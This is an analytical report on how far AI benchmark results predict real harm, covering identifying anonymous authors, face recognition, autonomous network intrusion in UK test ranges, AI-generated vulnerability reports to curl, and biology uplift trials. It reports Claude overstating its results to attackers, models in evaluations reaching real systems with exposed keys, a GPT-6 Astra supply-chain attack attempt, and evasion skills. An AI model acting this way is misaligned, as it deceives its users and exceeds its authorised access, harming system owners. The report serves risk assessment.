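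This result measures unusually directly how much a closed-world test raises the score, because the model and the texts were the same. Removing the list lowered the score by 21 percentage points. If removing it had been like expanding the pool from 3,672 people to the world's eight billion, the straight line that Lermen and colleagues fitted would have predicted a drop of about 56 points. The comparison with the fitted line is loose. But the drop was smaller because only a few thousand people could plausibly have written an expert review of a machine-learning paper, so the subject of a text can narrow the pool even when the attacker has no list.

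AI is much better at identifying people who have published a lot. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of a sample of Reddit comments. It was right 69% of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of the time for people who had not posted there in that period. Desai and colleagues also asked the model to rate how familiar it was with each account, and repeated the test five times. The model was right every time for 93% of comments from the accounts it rated most familiar, but for only 0.4% of comments from those it rated completely unfamiliar.

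These results support part of the argument that wrong guesses stay rare. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. At that rate, a million texts would still produce about 3,000 confident mistakes. If the model could recognise the author of only one text in 10,000, the same million texts would produce at most 100 correct names. The error rate might be lower for texts by unknown people, because the model's stated confidence should be lower.

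The same model can also pose different risks depending on how people access it. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 26% of the Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, but for only 1% when they used the interface for software developers. Rewriting text with AI protects anonymous authors only partly. It reduced the share of Reddit comments that Claude Opus 5.5 could attribute from 17% to 10%.

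This ability is also improving quickly. Opus 5.5, released less than two months before Fable 5.2, identified only about half as many of the original comments. A privacy assessment based on models from early 2026 would therefore already understate the risk to people who write a lot.

### Face recognition

Face recognition has also moved from controlled tests to searches of large crowds, and police forces have published counts of the results. At a football final in Cardiff in 2017, South Wales Police used cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong, a precision of 7%. In a 2019 independent report on six trials by London's Metropolitan Police, Fussey and Murray could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct.

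Later results were much better. The Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, or about three per million faces. The deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 99% of alerts were correct, even though only about one face in 3,000 led to an arrest.

A system can therefore have high precision even when matches are rare. Police facial recognition has achieved a false-positive rate close to the one Lermen and colleagues would need for their claim, and the police could demonstrate it because they had scanned millions of people who were not on their watchlists. But those watchlists held only thousands of people, while an internet search has millions of candidates. A face is also much more consistent evidence of identity than a person's comments about films.

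Larger databases make the cut-off more important. The US standards agency NIST regularly tests algorithms on galleries of more than a million police photographs. It often reports results at a cut-off where the algorithm wrongly names someone for 0.3% of the people who are not in the gallery. By 2025 the best algorithms missed fewer than 1% of the people who were in it. Even with that accuracy, if only one in 10,000 of the people searched for were in the gallery, about 97% of the names the algorithm gave would be wrong.

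Police can discover that an alert was false by stopping the person and checking their identity. But someone whom an AI tool wrongly links to an anonymous account may never find out why they were targeted.

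## Do results on test networks carry over to real computer systems?

An attempted break-in clearly works or fails, unlike a guess about who owns an anonymous account. Testers can therefore build a whole company network, let a model attack it and see whether the model gets in. They can also compare the result with real events, because AI already finds flaws in widely used software and criminals already use it in attacks.

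So far, success against weakly defended test networks seems to carry over to weakly defended real systems. There is much less evidence about well-defended systems. In December 2026, UK AISI reported for the first time that models had beaten its hardened test network, which no security team was watching.

### From quiz questions to real software

The simplest cyber tests consist of questions. They take few resources to run and show whether a model knows the subject, but a model can explain a type of flaw without being able to exploit one. Capture-the-flag puzzles require the model to act. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

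Other tests use known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in real programs instead of planted flaws, and the model must produce a working exploit. Real programs are larger and messier than puzzles, but the model may have read about their flaws during training. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench. On a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Part of that drop may be because the newer flaws were unfamiliar to the model. But the newer flaws may also be harder, since OpenAI rebuilt the test because the original had become too easy to distinguish between models.

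Tests on simulated networks, which testers call cyber ranges, are longer because the model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps across several machines and recover when something fails. With real, current software, nobody knows in advance whether there is a flaw to find.

### Three test networks in eight months

UK AISI's first simulated company network, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended, and the testers had planted a route to full control. The attack had 32 steps, and UK AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. A harder test network, Cooling Tower, simulated an industrial control system. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

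| Report | Network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
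| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Each version had only ten runs on The Last Ones, so the rise from three successes to six could be chance, although the newer version also succeeded on a network where the older one had failed. Even if the doubling is real, a small improvement in the success rate at each step is enough to produce it on a long attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would have to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attacks, and at 98.4% to finish 60%.

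Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower in April doesn't show how it would perform on industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment that made this range different.

Results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so UK AISI expected a higher limit to raise its score. The Decoder reported that older models such as GPT-4o stopped improving early, while the newest ones improved steeply beyond a million tokens. A test with a low limit would therefore hide much of the difference between old and new models.

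Zero Energy removed a major advantage that the earlier networks gave the attacker. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, so the models had to find a way in that the testers did not know about. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Both Astra models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its test networks before.

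GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people had spent five months building the network, not attacking it, although some news coverage contrasted those five months with the model's five hours. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

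Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. Results on other networks are more uncertain. All 23 successful runs were against the same network, so they are strong evidence that the models could reliably find a way into it. But a sample of one network can't show what share of hardened company networks the models could also get into reliably.

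### What Zero Energy left out

UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI reports that in tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, but a long attack takes many requests, and a refusal at any point could end it. The safeguards would not hinder someone who had stolen the model and removed them.

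A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker already inside the network would. The result is therefore better evidence of models' ability to move through a network than of their ability to get into one from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

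The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that these differences made it both harder and easier to attack, because the models had fewer possible ways in but also less to search through.

The most important omission was a security team. Zero Energy had automated controls, but nobody was watching for intruders and responding to them. Suppose a team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would then escape notice about 20% of the time, and one as long as GPT-6 Astra's only about 1%. Both models succeeded in every completed run on the undefended network, so they had the same success rate there, but their difference in speed might matter a great deal on a defended network.

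Irregular, an outside tester, found almost no progress in avoiding detection between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, compared the two models on short tasks that each tested a single skill. Scores rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion.

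These omissions mostly make the models look more dangerous than they would be against a defended company, but the test doesn't show the limit of their abilities either. UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for networks like Zero Energy, where a larger budget or better tools could only help, but the models might do worse on a network with defenders.

### What does a "Critical" rating mean?

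OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber risk and both Astra models "Critical". Under OpenAI's published definition, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

UK AISI says its results support the Critical rating, mainly because the models carried out a new attack of this kind. But Irregular had concluded in September that the capabilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two testers used different targets, and UK AISI's setup error may have helped the model. The testers may also mean different things by "hardened". The word can describe a network that follows good security practice, but many companies would also expect people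 to be monitoring it.

The rating justifies precautions better than it predicts attacks. It describes what a model can do without its safeguards, but the number of attacks also depends on who can use the model and what they want. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it limited the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to approved security users, and it continues to monitor them.

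### Finding flaws in real software

Success on puzzles has carried over to finding flaws in real programs. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. Exploiting them was much harder. The model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, even though the test had removed some of the browser's usual protections. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos Preview the next month, that model produced 181 working exploits.

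Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra has since found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems without human help.

These counts prove that AI can find flaws in real software, but they are not success rates. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the main aim of the Firefox work was to fix the browser, not to measure what the model could do. The models' recall is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws they missed. Precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is easier to measure because somebody has to read the reports.

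### The reports sent to curl

The best record of precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real, comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), curl's seven-person security team handled three or four reports a week in September 2025. Checking one could take from hours to several days, and only a small fraction were valid.

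Many of the bad reports came from people using AI. The share of all reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from about 15% to under 5%, and by mid-2025 about 20% of reports were fabricated, according to the software company Pinggy. Curl stopped paying rewards for valid reports at the end of January 2026.

The quality of reports then recovered. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the confirmed share at 15% to 16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. If the team received three and a half reports a week in 2025 and confirmed 5% of them, it would have confirmed about one vulnerability every six weeks. At twice the volume and 15%, it would confirm about one a week. But even with the confirmed share tripled, the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities would rise from about three a week to six.

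Better models probably explain much of the recovery. Ending the rewards also removed a reason to send junk, and the two changes came too close together for their effects to be separated using curl's figures alone. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, which the end of curl's rewards would not explain.

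The number of reports kept growing. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quoted. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3. Stenberg wrote that false reports had practically disappeared in the spring and that the harder problem was a high volume of good ones, although Pinggy blamed false reports for the closure. In October, the team received about ten reports a day for a time, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 24, 2026. It then made all but the most serious reports public so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) said the maintainers were close to the limit of what they could handle.

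A batch from Anthropic in November shows how much precision depends on what counts as a correct answer. Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl an email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

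Of the scan's reports, 91% identified something to fix and 11% identified a vulnerability. The maintainers rated all five vulnerabilities as low-severity. The one "completely wrong" report recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

The 11% is not clear evidence that AI had become less accurate since April, because curl had raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, and a sample of 45 is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 23%. Still, measuring danger by counting the vulnerabilities that an AI system reported would have overestimated it ninefold here. Many of the problems were also ones that no user had ever encountered.

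Attackers don't share the maintainers' burden of checking suspected flaws, because they can often test them automatically. Stenberg worried that attackers could use the same tools to find flaws before maintainers had fixed them.

### Have attacks risen with test scores?

Attackers used AI against real organisations before a model could complete a whole test network. In November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to run a spying campaign. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them.

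A test that requires a model to finish alone can therefore understate what the model can do for people who help it past the hard parts. Such a test would, however, catch a weakness seen in the campaign: Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic based its account on its own records and published few technical details that outsiders could verify.

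More evidence came from security evaluations that went wrong over the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. This fits UK AISI's conclusion in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems.

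Overall, attacks rose much later than test scores, if at all. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November officials had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of newly discovered flaws.

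On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no number for the rise. Such attacks would become more common even if the same criminals only switched tools. The two November statements are therefore compatible, because AI's share of attacks can grow before the total does.

The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, using freely available attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They did not use the abilities that had made the Zero Energy result so striking. The NCSC nevertheless described an "uplift in capability", because the software worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and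 efficiency more than their goals.

Models' better scores at finding unknown flaws did not quickly lead to more break-ins, partly because attackers can often use known flaws instead. Even hackers linked to governments often use flaws for which a fix already exists, because many organisations are slow to install it. An attacker with plenty of known flaws to choose from gains little from a model that finds new ones. A model that can cheaply check thousands of companies for known flaws would help much more.

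Patching has mixed effects for the same reason. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Each fix protects only the people who have installed it, so those who delay remain exposed.

Detection has probably limited the attacks too. The NCSC found AI-driven attacks noisy and easy to spot, so the lack of a security team in UK AISI's test networks looks like a serious omission. The NCSC also warned that future attack software might be stealthier. If it is, tests without defenders would become more like real use, even if models became no better at finding flaws.

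Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet reliable enough to use freely. The agency's annual report said that defenders, who control their own networks and can change them, would keep the structural advantage. Both can be true if defenders take time to use that advantage, and the rise since September fits Chismon's view of the short term.

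### A forecast that was too low and an alarm that was too high

UK AISI underestimated how soon a model would beat Zero Energy. When the results came out in December 2026, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute had already revised its forecasts upwards several times that year, but progress was still faster than it predicted. Its expectation would have looked reasonable in the summer, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. The setup error may account for some of the surprise, and the corrected version of the range should show how much.

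The alarm over Mythos Preview in April 2026 was excessive, at least if taken as a forecast of imminent disaster. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. By June, according to Epoch AI, sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

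The forecast of disaster was wrong because it assumed that skill at finding and exploiting flaws would lead directly to damage. UK AISI's evidence in April was that the model had succeeded in three of ten runs against a small network with no defenders, and the institute had said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The sceptics' evidence is also limited, because Anthropic's initiative may have prevented some attacks by getting flaws fixed, and two months was too short a time to judge. The NCSC did begin to see attacks in September, but they were cheap to carry out, easy to detect and mostly preventable with ordinary security measures.

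## Do AI gains on biology tests carry over to the laboratory?

An AI model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, but people still have to do most biological experiments by hand. A model that answers biology questions well may therefore be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. In two studies, mid-2025 models more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer but made no clear difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work.

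The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. So few people succeeded that the researchers could rule out only large effects, and many failures on one task involved mistakes that newer models may help people avoid.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions concern practical problems in virology experiments, the kind a researcher might take to a more experienced colleague. In the format Zhang and colleagues describe, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes all the true statements and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

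Experts averaged 22% on the test, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except AI and their colleagues. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the laboratory trial's investigators. Later models from OpenAI and Google have also scored well above the experts.

Beating the experts on this test means less than it seems to, because a virologist who scores 22% can still run an experiment when there is time to look things up, ask someone or try again. The test also leaves out the first part of solving a problem, since an expert has already noticed what matters and described it in the right terms. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model could advise a trained researcher,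 but weaker evidence that a novice could use the advice.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of novices. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. Most did only one task, either with or without AI. Those with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

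Overall accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from roughly 5% to 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, more than the experts scored. The largest gain in percentage points was on a coding exercise about DNA fragments, from 17% to 78%.

Only ten people took the virology test, so these results are better evidence about the questions than about how much novices differ from one another. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which could have helped them get more from AI than most beginners would.

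Novices with AI often scored lower than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25%, compared with 33% for experts and 49% for a model alone. Refusals probably don't explain much of the gap, because about 90% of the people using AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

A likelier reason is that novices could not tell which answers to trust. Most tried to check the models' answers, but when novices said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer loses only one mark in an online test but might set laboratory work back several days.

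AI also gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Everyone received the scientific paper the task was based on, so there was less for AI to find. This is weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. But it fits the idea that uplift depends heavily on what resources people would have without AI.

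### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to work in a laboratory either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, although half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

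The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the core workflow, which modelled the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as many times as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests.

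AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone:

| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
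| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which raises the chance that one significant result was luck.

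AI users also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, on average, than people without AI. With a later deadline, some of the people without AI might have caught up, so a trial of fixed length can't fully distinguish between AI helping people work faster and AI enabling them to do something they otherwise couldn't.

The AI group also tended to make more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after liquid handling into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 comparisons. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Based on how far each person got, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

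After seeing how few people had succeeded, the team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounted for differences in skill between participants and used the results from each task to help estimate the others. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62).

The combined estimate uses much more data than the count of people who finished the core workflow. But it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, and the AI group did slightly worse at cloning. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. The data suggest that AI probably helped modestly, although it may not have helped at all.

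### What can nine successes rule out?

Nine people finished the core workflow, four with AI and five without. Three more successes in the AI group would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.38. Active Site, which ran the trial, likewise warns in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

The interval for the core workflow ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, so the data are compatible with AI doubling the share of novices who finish. (The interval for the combined estimate has the same upper end by coincidence.)

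The laboratory results are harder to reconcile with gains as large as those in the computer-based study. The starting points were similar. Without AI, 6.6% of people completed the laboratory workflow, and accuracy in the computer-based study was about 5%. If AI had increased the completion rate 3.4-fold, as it did accuracy, about 22% of the AI group would have finished. That increase is above the interval for the ratio of completion rates. The 12-point gain in accuracy is also above the interval for the difference in completion rates, which runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points.

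The trial ruled out the effect its designers expected if that effect is measured as the difference between completion rates, but not if it is measured as their ratio. The designers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. That is a difference of 21.6 percentage points, which is far too large to be consistent with the data, and a ratio of 2.15, which is consistent with them.

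Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that AI gave no help.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. Without AI, 18% of participants managed the cloning task, 12% produced the virus, and at least 6.6% did both. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, only about 2% would have done both. Multiplying the success rates of separate tasks would therefore have underestimated how many people could do everything. The average novice's performance is also a poor guide to that of the most capable novice, who may matter more if thousands of people try.

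Absolute success rates in the trial may not be a good estimate of those outside it. Participants had the advantage of a working laboratory and simplified tasks, and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. It is unclear how these conditions affected the difference that AI made.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

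In the months after the trial, some people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how gained by doing something rather than reading about it. Others thought the models had not been good enough. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The trial's main result was how many people finished, which doesn't favor either explanation.

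Participants' notebooks and conversations with the models gave better evidence. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, used them to reconstruct what happened in the cloning task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how, which a person with a computer and the right information can do without any laboratory skill.

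The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Since only 12 of them succeeded, the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues counted again, using each person's last attempt:

| Stage of the cloning task | AI users remaining |
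|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a choice that could not have worked and 17 had made a workable one. The success rate among people who began the hands-on work with a workable choice was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

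Hong and colleagues found that AI users made their first requests sooner but were no quicker to make correct ones, partly because the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found their largest gain on an exercise about DNA fragments, but their participants could program and had a clearly defined problem to solve. In the laboratory, novices had to work out what the problem was and give the model enough information to solve it.

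The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone else. People who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed even if they had chosen well. The counts cover only the AI group, so they show where its members failed, but not how AI changed their chances of success.

If all 60 had made a workable choice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group without AI, and the risk ratio would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. Better advice on one decision could therefore have turned an apparent disadvantage into a sizeable benefit, although most of the AI group would still have failed.

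### Would newer models help novices more?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The newer models also handle badly written requests better, which matters at least as much for novices, who may not know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find more uplift.

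This is good evidence that one cause of failure has become less important. But the comparison tested only the advice, and a participant might still leave out a crucial detail, ignore good advice or make a mistake at the bench. Cloning was also only one of three tasks in the core workflow.

If better advice doubled the number of AI users who finished, from four to eight, a repeat of the trial at the same size would probably still find no significant difference between the groups. The completion rate would be 10.4% with AI and 6.6% without. To detect the improvement, researchers would need more people, easier tasks or more time, or they could decide in advance to measure progress through the steps.

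Earlier trials offer some evidence that uplift grows as models improve, although most tested written plans. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND studied 36 people who planned hypothetical biological attacks with or without AI. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. Refusals also hindered some participants, so the results partly reflected the models' safeguards.

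OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. AI raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' answers by 0.25, but again the gains were not significant. Anthropic's 2025 trials found larger effects. Plans made with AI scored about 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as plans made without it. In 2026, Anthropic reported that biologists with AI averaged 0.64 on a planning task, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

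The results have become more worrying over time, but the trials used different tasks, participants and scoring, so they don't establish a trend. In one small 2025 trial by Esvelt, trained biologists who used AI to predict the effects of an unfamiliar biological threat did slightly worse than those without it, partly because the models' answers misled them.

Trials with physical work have been rarer. Before the Active Site trial, no published one had more than ten participants. In one by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), ten novices worked in a real laboratory. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study that small can show where people get stuck but can't give a useful estimate of uplift.

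### How strong is the hands-on barrier?

Better advice would matter less if novices lacked the skill to follow it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on this obstacle. They say the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their team at SecureBio has about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

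The trial supports the view that, for some basic skills, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than the term suggests, with or without AI. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a teacher. Yet 55% of the novices without AI taught themselves to grow cells. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so novices can evidently pick up some tacit knowledge from videos.

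But the same trial shows that practical skill mattered. Of the 29 AI users who made a workable choice in the cloning task, 17 still failed. More than 80% of each group did not produce the virus, though some may have run out of time or failed an earlier task. Jia and colleagues argue persuasively that inexperience alone should not reassure anyone, but the evidence does not support dismissing it as a barrier.

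AI may also become better at helping with practical work. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so they never showed a model what their experiment looked like. But people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, nor were people who used AI more, so persuading novices to use the mid-2025 models more often might have achieved little.

Newer tests are meant to measure skills that question sets miss. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built around charts and images from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and unclear images common in ordinary laboratory work. Using raw data should make the benchmark a better guide to whether a model can advise someone whose experiment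 has gone wrong, but it does not test whether that person can carry out the advice.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether AI agents could decide what to do next in a research project. They took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave each agent the evidence available at the time and compared its proposal with what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

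A score of 41% does not mean that an experiment has a 41% chance of success, because the laboratory's own decision may not have been the only good one, and a novice following an established procedure faces fewer open questions than a researcher looking for a new drug. Still, the result suggests that even the models of late 2026 could struggle to guide a beginner through a problem with no standard solution.

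Robots could do some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can write instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and its developers also had an OpenAI model direct a real one. The model had to calculate the amounts of liquid, while a human assistant photographed the equipment and told it what each container held. A robot reduces the manual skill needed, but its user has to obtain it and set it up correctly. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their results to people who have such tools.

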